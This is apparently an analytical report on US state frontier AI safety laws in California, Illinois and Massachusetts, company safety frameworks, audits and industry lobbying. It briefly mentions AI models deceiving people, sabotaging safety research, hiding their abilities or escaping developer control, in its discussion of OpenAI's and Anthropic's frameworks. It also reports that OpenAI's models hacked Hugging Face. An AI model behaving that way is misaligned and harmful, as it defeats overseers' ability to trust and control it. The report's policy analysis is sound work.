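| Explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Done by four, partly by xAI | xAI dropped the capability thresholds in its draft and kept limits on how a model behaves in tests |
| Describe internal governance | Done by Anthropic and OpenAI, partly by the rest | The other three scored 16% or less on governance in the SaferAI study |
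| Summarize risk assessments when releasing a model | Mostly done by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly by Meta and xAI | The first three commonly published system or model cards; xAI released Grok 4 without one |
| Publish and justify material changes to the framework | Partly done, but new for xAI | Zhu found no explanation for any of xAI's four revisions |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | Partly done | Anthropic had one for breaches of its policy; the scorecards found gaps among lower-ranked companies |
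| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | New | The state had no system for receiving them |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | New | The state had no system for receiving them |
| Pay penalties for breaking the framework or misrepresenting compliance | New | Companies mostly policed their own promises |

SB 53 asks about dangerous capabilities, so xAI would have had to add something to its framework, though the act doesn't specify how much. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the framework aimed to keep a model from answering more than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and from being dishonest half the time or more on a test called MASK. These thresholds limit how a model behaves with its safeguards in place. They don't show whether the model could help build a weapon if someone removed those safeguards.

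Even where a company already had a similar practice, SB 53 can require more. Anthropic's staff could already report breaches of its policy anonymously. Under the act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must also give the person who made the report monthly updates and share disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter.

Of the new duties, the summaries about internal use could give officials the most information. Developers increasingly use their strongest models internally to automate AI research, often before anyone outside the company has access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says that these uses face limited outside oversight and that developers have little guidance on what to disclose. It recommends covering a model's capabilities, how the company uses it,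 the safeguards and who is in charge. SB 53 requires only a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't list what the summary must contain, and the public can't read it.

The duty to report incidents is new but narrow because of the late amendments to the bill. In August 2026, after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said the law should go further, according to Fortune (2026).

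### Separate frameworks for legal compliance

Anthropic became the first major developer to set out a plan for complying with SB 53 when it published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and the risks of a model sabotaging its developer's work or escaping its control. It describes how Anthropic sorts models into tiers by capability, what safeguards it applies, and how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

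Anthropic said that much of this reflected practices it had followed for years. It said it would use the new framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law.

Having two documents benefits Anthropic. A company that puts all its ambitions into its legal framework risks a penalty whenever it falls short, so it has a reason to promise less. It can instead keep the more ambitious promises in a separate document that carries less legal risk. The disadvantage for the public is that the state then enforces the less ambitious text. Stelling and colleagues had both documents available and scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

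Other companies may be doing the same. TensorFeed, a website that names no author, reports that OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework as a voluntary policy. This is weak evidence, but OpenAI would have the same incentive as Anthropic to separate the two.

The legal effect of this separation is unclear. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented "technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, and a voluntary policy could fit that definition. The act doesn't specify whether a company with two such documents may choose which one binds it. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it would risk breaking the law.

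### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The old policy had promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 drops that promise, which many readers had taken as a commitment to pause if necessary. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, points out that the promise had always been conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection.

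Several other commitments also became weaker or disappeared:

- Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights moved from Anthropic's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.
- Anthropic had promised to make a documented case that risks were acceptable once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of past progress into one.
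- Radiological and nuclear risks no longer appear as categories.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of disclosure. Every three to six months, it will publish a "risk report" that gives an overall judgment of the danger and explains its decisions to proceed. It will also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although it does not treat those goals as firm commitments.

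Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The loss of the pause commitment at first alarmed Williams and Freund, but they came to view the rewrite more favorably, mainly because of the new reports. They thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. But they worried that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without disclosing more in return.

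Other developers may have retreated too. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. This doesn't show that Anthropic's rewrite caused the other changes.

The rewrite also tests Anthropic's argument that SB 53 would counter competitive pressure. In December 2025 the company said that the law ensured companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Two months later it publicly abandoned one of its own, and gave competition as a central reason. SB 53 could not have prevented this, because it doesn't require strong safeguards. Williams and Freund concluded that a company facing this problem should press harder for stronger regulation.

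SB 53 did constrain large developers in one respect. The compliance framework it requires must address catastrophic risk as the law defines it, which includes expert-level help with radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could drop those subjects from its voluntary policy, but it still had to address them in its compliance framework.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Under SB 53, a company must publish a changed framework and justify the change within 30 days, but only if the change is a "material modification", and it doesn't need state approval. Read literally, the law means a company could work under a weaker framework for up to 30 days before publishing it. Releasing a model during that time would be risky, because the company would have to summarize the steps it had taken under its framework without misleading anyone about them.

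If the legal framework is only the compliance document, as Anthropic's arrangement implies, the February rewrite did not trigger this duty. That made little practical difference, because Anthropic published its reasons and a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts anyway. When the company made further changes in April, Zhu found five material changes across 61 commitments, and the markup showed all five.

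Changes to Anthropic's SB 53 compliance framework have been harder to trace than changes to its voluntary policy. By July 2026 the framework was in its fourth version. Anthropic publishes a list of what changed, but it has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders can't check the list against them. Although SB 53 is a transparency law, it doesn't require companies to keep old versions online.

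Zhu's wider findings suggest that a justification alone would omit many changes. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions by several companies. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. By a strict test, 64% of all material changes were "silent", meaning that a reader of the company's explanation would not learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. By a lenient test, which counts a vague mention as disclosure, the figure was 30%. Companies were also more likely to leave a change out of their explanations if it weakened a commitment than if it strengthened one.

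These figures are tentative because an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the entries individually, and no second person coded them independently. The framework versions also go back to 2023, so the results describe companies' habits, not the effect of SB 53. Zhu proposes that lawmakers require companies to list every changed commitment as well as explain why they revised the framework. This would take little extra work, and the case for it doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

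### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and treated it as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the model's system card, OpenAI called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments, citing what the framework required for models treated as High risk.

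*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in testing.

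OpenAI's answer had two weak points. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the new model's system card to clarify the meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't show that the model lacked this ability, especially because the model's less advanced predecessor had led rankings for completing tasks independently.

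The allegation does not prove a violation, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

An enforcement case would probably depend on what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model. SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements about compliance but not a breach of the framework itself, so an honest misreading might not protect OpenAI from a penalty. If the clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification. It had no such duty if the clarification only explained the existing meaning, but the act doesn't define "material modification".

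Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI's possible violation was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The act does prescribe little, but OpenAI now had to defend its conduct as lawful, whereas a year earlier it could have treated the complaint as a disagreement about company policy.

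### What compliance costs

Neither the Legislature's findings in SB 53 nor Anthropic's post about its compliance framework gives a dollar figure for the cost of complying. The Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and Anthropic called the required practices "achievable".

Any estimate of SB 53's cost would depend heavily on what it counted. Anthropic says it put its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in place at a reasonable cost to its operations. It did so under its own policy in May 2025, before SB 53 became law, and the act does not require those particular safeguards, so including them would greatly exaggerate the law's cost. A fair estimate for Anthropic would cover only the additional work, such as drafting and updating a second framework, preparing summaries for the state, running the staff reporting channel and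 paying lawyers to check all of it.

SB 53 would require more new work from a company without a safety framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to publish full frameworks. If any of them qualified as a large developer under SB 53, it would have to write a framework and set up the testing and governance described in it, although it could choose a modest version of each.

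Companies also face a legal risk that grows with the number of specific promises in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but regard that exposure as part of the accountability that frameworks are supposed to provide. SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so a company can avoid the exposure by promising less.

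## OpenAI's campaign for matching state laws and the Illinois audit law

In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to accept the EU Code in place of the state's own rules, but by May 2026 it was asking other large states to copy California. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called this strategy "reverse federalism" in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. He wanted big states to "come together and mirror each other" until they had created a national standard in practice. His next target was Illinois, where OpenAI eventually supported yearly independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

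### How reverse federalism is supposed to work

Companies that want one national rule usually ask Congress for it. Under Lehane's plan, several large states first pass nearly identical laws, and Congress can later turn the shared text into a federal law. Semafor reported in June that OpenAI was already urging Congress to build on the state laws.

Politico describes the plan as a fallback. The tech industry had spent nearly a year unsuccessfully pressing Congress to block state AI laws. Lehane said he would still choose a federal law if he could "wave a magic wand", but he had concluded that Democratic states like California would regulate anyway and that companies could only influence "what kind" of rules. He hoped that California, New York and Illinois would become templates for other Democratic-led states. He suggested that Republican-led states might put more emphasis on children's safety,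 in which case their laws would match less closely.

Lehane also said that OpenAI had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the two governors. He said Newsom and Hochul worried that their states would lose some of the AI industry's business if the laws were too strict. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who has often clashed with the company, also thinks it had influence. He told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53, and had watered down New York's law largely by pressing Hochul to follow California's.

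Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said the governor's AI decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder" and that any suggestion otherwise was false. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico.

Lehane and Calvin disagree about most things, so their agreement here is fairly good evidence that OpenAI lobbied both governors and had some effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect was. Neither is a neutral witness, since Lehane benefits as a lobbyist from looking influential and OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53. Politico doesn't quote either of them naming a provision that changed at the company's request. California didn't grant OpenAI's main public request, that signing the EU Code should be enough. Gallegos could also be right that no single company engineered the law, even if OpenAI was one of several that shaped it.

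OpenAI's strategy looks more coherent in hindsight than it did at the time. Calvin said that everything the company did before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", and its differing requests to the White House and California in 2025 support his view. OpenAI did not have a California law that it wanted other states to copy until SB 53 passed.

### The privacy laws Lehane took as a model

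Lehane said he had modeled the plan on the tech industry's success with data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, and lobbyists secured nearly identical laws in state after state. According to Politico, privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing companies over violations.

The frontier AI laws have the same gap. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce them, and individuals have no "private right of action", meaning they can't sue over a violation, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California makes an exception for employees who suffer retaliation. Otherwise, if a developer breaks its own safety framework and the attorney general doesn't act, nobody else can bring a case under the state's law.

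This gap probably matters less for frontier AI than for privacy, at least before a disaster, because a company that skips a safety test may not yet have harmed anyone who could sue. A company that sells someone's data has already wronged a particular person. After a disaster, the victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim unless another law barred it.

Lehane told Politico that OpenAI, unlike the privacy lobbyists, was asking for relatively strong rules, because government oversight would give the public confidence in AI. But weeks earlier, OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have barred victims of a catastrophe from suing for negligence.

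### Three bills in Illinois

Illinois legislators considered two competing bills in early 2026. SB 3444 would have protected developers from lawsuits, while SB 3261 would have given them new duties. Legislators later moved SB 3261 to a different bill number, SB 315.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support from developers | OpenAI, which later disavowed the liability shield | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
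| What developers must do | Publish safety and transparency reports to qualify for protection | Publish a public safety and child protection plan, and report incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| Liability | No liability for catastrophic harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly | Liability for certain serious harms to children | No new right for individuals to sue |
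| Audits | None reported | Audits of the plans | Every year from 2028 |
| Outcome | Still in committee in April 2026 | Became SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026 |

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on 4 February (PPC Land, 2026). The official summary opens with the bill's liability shield (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The shield covered "critical harms", which Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* describes as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer also had to have published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026).

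SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability only in the worst cases. If a terrorist used a model to make a chemical weapon that killed 200 people, and the victims' families proved that the developer had been negligent in testing its safeguards, the developer would have owed them nothing as long as it had published its reports, because negligence is less serious than recklessness. The families could have sued if the same weapon had killed 20 people and done little damage to property.

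Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to a Transformer article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026). Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

Anthropic opposed it too. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state and local government relations, said that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". His description slightly overstates the liability shield, which would not have protected a reckless developer. Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reported that Anthropic was also working behind the scenes to change or kill the bill.

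SB 3261, the bill Anthropic preferred, went beyond catastrophic risk. According to Fortune, it would have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death, including through self-harm. That would have mattered to OpenAI, which already faced wrongful death lawsuits from families of people who had died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. SB 315 does not seem to include this liability. The text that the Illinois General Assembly published after the Senate's amendments defines a safety framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks alone, and one amendment specified that the bill created no civil liability.

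### OpenAI's explanation for supporting SB 3444

In mid-May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because the bill contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and "helped establish a pathway toward harmonization with emerging national standards". She wrote that OpenAI had been silent about the safe harbor and that some people had mistaken its silence for support. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Lehane later called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the safe harbor.

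OpenAI may well have said nothing about the shield in its testimony. But the shield was the bill's central provision, and people would normally assume that a company supporting a bill without reservation supports that provision too. Perhaps OpenAI's lobbyists paid too little attention to the shield, or perhaps the company changed its mind after the public reaction. The published statements don't show which.

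Neither California nor New York protects developers from lawsuits over catastrophes, so on its most important point SB 3444 would have made Illinois law less like theirs. Niedermeyer nevertheless justified OpenAI's support for the bill as a step toward harmonizing state laws.

### How SB 315 changed and passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced SB 315 on 13 May. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators were trying to create a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists" (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). Anthropic and OpenAI testified for the bill.

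The audit requirement caused the most trouble in committee. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, complained that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor. The following week, legislators amended the bill in response to requests from Anthropic, the state emergency management agency, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supported the bill. The amendments:

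- clarified who may carry out an audit and what it should include;
- set out how to protect a developer's proprietary information during an audit;
- moved a key deadline from 2027 to 2028;
- added requirements to the safety framework;
- made large developers file disclosure statements and pay fees toward the cost of administering the act;
- specified that the act creates no civil liability.

Schweikert doesn't say who asked for which change. Anthropic had an obvious interest in protecting proprietary information, but so did every other large developer. Curran's complaint explains the rules on auditors' qualifications at least as well as Anthropic's interests do. Some of the amendments also brought the bill closer to New York's law, which already required ownership statements and fees from large developers.

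The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties to have a safety framework and to undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The delay makes little difference for frameworks, since California already requires the same companies to publish them. It does give developers an extra year without an outside audit, though auditors also get time to prepare.

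The Senate passed the bill 52–5, and the House passed it unanimously on 27 May, as Crowell & Moring reported. Governor JB Pritzker said the same day that he would sign it and did so on 6 July.

Where California and New York differ, Illinois mostly chose the stricter rule. Its law has New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the same maximum penalties (Latham & Watkins, 2026), along with whistleblower protections like California's.

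Lawyers disagree about whether the three states' laws are harmonized. Davis Wright Tremaine says the states have created "a de facto national compliance standard", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois has added to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible, because the laws differ but a developer can follow the strictest version of each rule everywhere. For example, a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor breaks no rule in California or New York.

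### What the trade groups asked for

The main technology trade groups opposed SB 315, largely because of the audits. Most of them made other requests rather than asking Illinois to copy California and New York, which don't require audits.

| Group | What it asked for or objected to | How it used the California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Objected to audits without national standards or certification for auditors | Not mentioned in its reported statement |
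| NetChoice | Reject the bill, remove the audits or study them first; later, veto the bill or strike the audit section | Told the governor that it was misleading to call the bill aligned with them |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | Veto the bill and study audits first | Not mentioned; cited Virginia and Connecticut instead |
| Chamber of Progress | Reject the bill | Not mentioned in its reported remarks |
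| Consumer Technology Association | Wait and see how other states' laws work | Welcomed efforts to align with other states |
| American Innovators Network | Objected to the audits | Said the audits broke a plan for three matching laws |

The American Innovators Network came closest to asking for matching state laws. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, complained that the audits violated the principle "that we would have three states all following the same framework". He did not say who had agreed to this principle. The year before, his group had campaigned against New York's bill outright. It seems to have preferred no state laws, and to have turned to matching ones once two states had acted.

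NetChoice's requests changed over a week. Amy Bos, its vice president of government affairs, did not mention California or New York in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (Bos, 2026), which she submitted to a House committee on 26 May. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request* (Bos, 2026), dated 2 June, she disputed supporters' claims that the bill aligned with those states' laws. She told Pritzker that it "goes materially further" and asked him to veto it, or at least to strike the audit section. Striking that section would have left Illinois with a law much like the other two, although she did not explicitly ask for alignment.

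Some of Bos's testimony may describe an earlier draft of the bill. She objected to a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a vague rule about emotional distress in children, but she dropped both objections in her letter to the governor.

CCIA also wanted Illinois to match existing state policies, specifically those that required the least of developers. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) recommended the approach of Virginia and Connecticut over that of the two states with frontier AI laws. Virginia had told a state department to study whether independent organizations could verify AI systems, whether objective measures of risk exist, and whether the state could license the verifiers. CCIA wanted Illinois to answer such questions before requiring any audits.

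The Consumer Technology Association (2026) thanked Illinois for trying to align some of its proposals with other states' laws, then asked it to wait until those states had implemented them and policymakers had evaluated the results. It also objected that the bill lacked a clear safe harbor and did not settle who is liable when someone else modifies a model.

### Whether the audits are workable

All of these groups had a reasonable point about auditors. The law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are no generally accepted standards for auditing frontier AI safety, and nobody licenses people to do it. Two honest auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company, and a developer might not know in advance what would satisfy either.

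The objection is a weaker argument against having any requirement at all. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the start date leaves enough time to prepare and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing expertise and standards. Few firms will train specialists for a service that nobody has to buy. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, expects that developers can use the big accounting firms, or perhaps research organizations such as METR. Bos's claim that the bill "contains no standards for what audits should assess" also seems too strong, because the May amendments had clarified what an audit should include. But if usable standards still don't exist by 2028, companies could be paying for reports that mean little.

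The argument about start-ups is much less convincing. Kudon said that small companies with few or no lawyers would have to spend scarce money on compliance, but the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He replied that this is "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a company with that much revenue can afford a lawyer.

### Why OpenAI's support for audits matters

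OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before either chamber had voted on it. The bill's audits would start two years earlier than the ones legislators had removed from SB 53. If OpenAI had wanted only to spread SB 53's terms, it should have sided with Kudon. Calvin told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised, because he had expected the company to push for an Illinois law "the same as New York and California, without audits".

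OpenAI may also have endorsed SB 315 partly to show that it was not trying to escape accountability, since it announced its support around the time it disavowed the shield in SB 3444. Calvin thought Illinois looked like a "deliberate reset" after the company had perhaps realized that some of its earlier tactics were not working.

The audits may also be a relatively small burden for OpenAI. Wisor described the auditor's job as checking whether AI labs "in fact adhere to their safety commitments", which the labs still write themselves. Competitors must also pay for audits, and Anthropic's Fernandez praised SB 315 for setting "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet".

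But an outside auditor could still make a difference. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project had to rely on public documents. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have examined how the company interpreted its framework at the time and whether its tests supported that interpretation. A yearly audit might have come months after the release, but OpenAI would have known beforehand that an auditor would check.

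OpenAI publicly supported a rule stricter than any then in force in a US state, which counts against the claim that it would accept only what California already required. But OpenAI may not have wanted audits from the start. Anthropic and Secure AI were already supporting the bill, and no public evidence suggests that OpenAI proposed the audit section.

### The July list and "policy creep"

Nine days after Pritzker signed the act, OpenAI set out what it wanted from other states. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, listed three core elements:

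- a documented safety framework, with risk assessments that developers disclose to the public;
- reports of serious safety incidents;
- independent, objective audits.

Lehane wrote that states should keep aligning on these elements "as California, New York, and Illinois have". Only Illinois requires audits, so California and New York would have to add them to match all the core elements OpenAI listed. Lehane did not ask them to do so, and said only that Illinois had "complemented" the other two laws.

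The list omits whistleblower protections, which both California and Illinois have. Later in the same post, Lehane included these protections and strong security standards among the requirements OpenAI wanted in federal law. A state that followed his list exactly would therefore protect employees less than California does, unless its other laws already covered them.

Lehane accepted that legislators often add provisions to win votes. But he warned that without "discipline", the country risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that would be hard to enforce, confuse consumers and take developers' resources away from safety, especially at small companies. The revenue threshold weakens his point about small companies, but a patchwork could still be a problem if states used conflicting definitions or required the same information in several formats.

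As in his letter to Newsom, he also wanted states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Under the existing state laws, states mostly don't do such work. Even in Illinois, independent third parties carry out the audits, not state officials.

Lehane gave no example of a provision that would count as policy creep. The term could cover a requirement to file a redundant form, which would add work without making anyone safer, or a duty to report stolen model weights before anyone is hurt, which legislators in California and New York had considered and dropped. A state that adopted all three of OpenAI's core elements and added such a duty could still face the objection that it had gone too far.

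## Disputes over stricter rules in Massachusetts and California, July to autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported Illinois's audit law, but within weeks they disagreed over Massachusetts. Anthropic backed a proposal there that goes well beyond the Illinois law, while OpenAI asked the state for a law similar to Illinois's. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had not supported until Governor Newsom signed it.

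### Anthropic's case for raising the bar

In July, Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told Politico, "Transparency and self-reporting, we don't believe are sufficient anymore." *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026), a California lawyer's commentary on Politico's report, calls Anthropic's strategy a ratchet, in which each state demands more than the one before.

Anthropic's record mostly fits that description. It supported California's disclosure law, then New York's higher fines and shorter deadline, then Illinois's audits. But the New York law it welcomed was much weaker than the bill legislators first passed, so Anthropic has not always insisted on the strictest text available.

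Anthropic also changed its view of transparency laws. In 2024 it considered them too weak on their own, but in 2025 it proposed one and endorsed SB 53. Its position in July 2026 roughly fits the timetable for stricter rules that it gave Newsom in 2024. Anthropic now argues that governments may need legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Willing (2026), in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*. The Massachusetts proposal would not give them that much authority.

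### What Massachusetts would require

The proposal covers the same large frontier developers as SB 53. It is a small part of a $575.4 million economic development package that the state Senate passed on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

Eight days earlier, on 16 July, the Senate's budget committee had released a version that required much less. That version, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), copied most of SB 53 and set up a commission to study third-party audits. CCIA and NetChoice had wanted the same for Illinois. On 23 July Senator Rush offered an amendment, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), that deleted the commission and required outside checks straight away. The bill that the Senate passed, as Ryan (2026) describes it in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies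 Crackdown*, matches the amendment on its main points.

| | Senate text of 16 July | With the 23 July amendment | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of whether the developer complies | A commission studies the idea | Every year | Every year |
| Outside evaluation of the models' dangers | A commission studies the idea | At least every 120 days | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
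| Maximum fines | $1 million, then $3 million | Same | Same |
| Start of main duties | January 2028 | July 2027, with audits and evaluations from January 2027 at the earliest | January 2028 |

The amendment would require a large developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering the models it has released and any much more capable ones it uses internally. The report would have to give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. Within 30 days of publishing it, the developer would have to hire an independent evaluator to conduct a review.

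The evaluator would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. It would also review the developer's report and say whether it disagreed with any of the claims. It would have access to the developer's most capable models and to unredacted documents, though the developer could impose reasonable security rules. The evaluator would then publish its findings, with limited redactions.

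The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes evaluations every four months, which corresponds to the 120-day interval. The developer's own risk report has a separate interval of roughly six months.

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to testing for biological weapons risk with a short written quiz. The model does badly on the quiz, and the company releases the model. An Illinois auditor would find that the company had kept its commitment. A Massachusetts evaluator could test the model directly, discover that it gives expert help with a weapon, and say so publicly. The state could not use the finding to halt development, but customers, investors and legislators would know about it.

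The 16 July text also counts any theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt, restoring a rule that California and New York had dropped. The amendment didn't change this. A developer would therefore have to report a theft within 15 days. Illinois sets a shorter deadline, so copying its law in full would make this part of the proposal stricter.

### How far the proposal suits Anthropic

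Fernandez wrote that the Senate's bill "raises the bar on AI safety" while leaving room for innovation, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Ryan reports that Anthropic also calls the bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

Anthropic supported independent evaluators before the Senate adopted the requirement. Tokmakov described this support on 19 July, when the committee's text included only a commission, so the company was asking for more than the Senate draft contained. In California, Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 only after legislators removed the audits. The published Massachusetts amendment names only Senator Rush, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic or anyone else helped to write it.

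Part of the proposal would still be easy for Anthropic to follow, because its voluntary policy already commits it to a very similar risk report every three to six months. A competitor that doesn't publish such reports would have more new work. The outside evaluations are a bigger concession, because Anthropic could not control what a critical evaluator published about its models.

The design is also consistent with Anthropic's old objection to governments writing technical standards. The Massachusetts attorney general would set standards for who is qualified to be an evaluator, but the state would not tell evaluators which tests to run. The attorney general would also look into licensing evaluators and could publish ratings of their work.

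### The objections from OpenAI and Google

Donnie Fowler, who heads US state policy at OpenAI, wanted Massachusetts to follow Illinois. He told Ryan that differences between state laws don't make anyone safer. "It just means confusion," he said. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI executives made the same request in letters to lawmakers in August, warning that "fragmented oversight" across the country would be an "unhappy result". Google also opposes the AI provisions, but the PYMNTS report quotes no reasons from the company.

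The charge that this bill would cause confusion is weak. Massachusetts would add a duty to those in Illinois without contradicting any of them, and the two states describe the yearly audit in similar terms, so one audit might satisfy both. OpenAI could fairly complain about the extra work, but it could obey both states' rules.

OpenAI also argued that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worry lawmakers. The amendment doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and a developer could launch one the day after a review ended. Evaluations could still delay releases indirectly, by taking up the time of the staff who prepare them or by making a company nervous about a bad report. Giving outsiders access to a model with strong hacking skills also carries some security risk.

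Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison conveys the difference in effort well, but it also implies that the audit OpenAI prefers would not examine a frontier model's inner workings, where the catastrophic risk comes from.

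Better objections concern the details of the amendment. A developer that published two risk reports a year would face at least three evaluations, so evaluators would sometimes review the same report again. Read literally, the amendment could also start yearly audits in January 2027, six months before the duties that auditors are supposed to check take effect. The attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to publish standards for evaluators, so the first evaluations might happen before anyone had defined who was qualified to do them.

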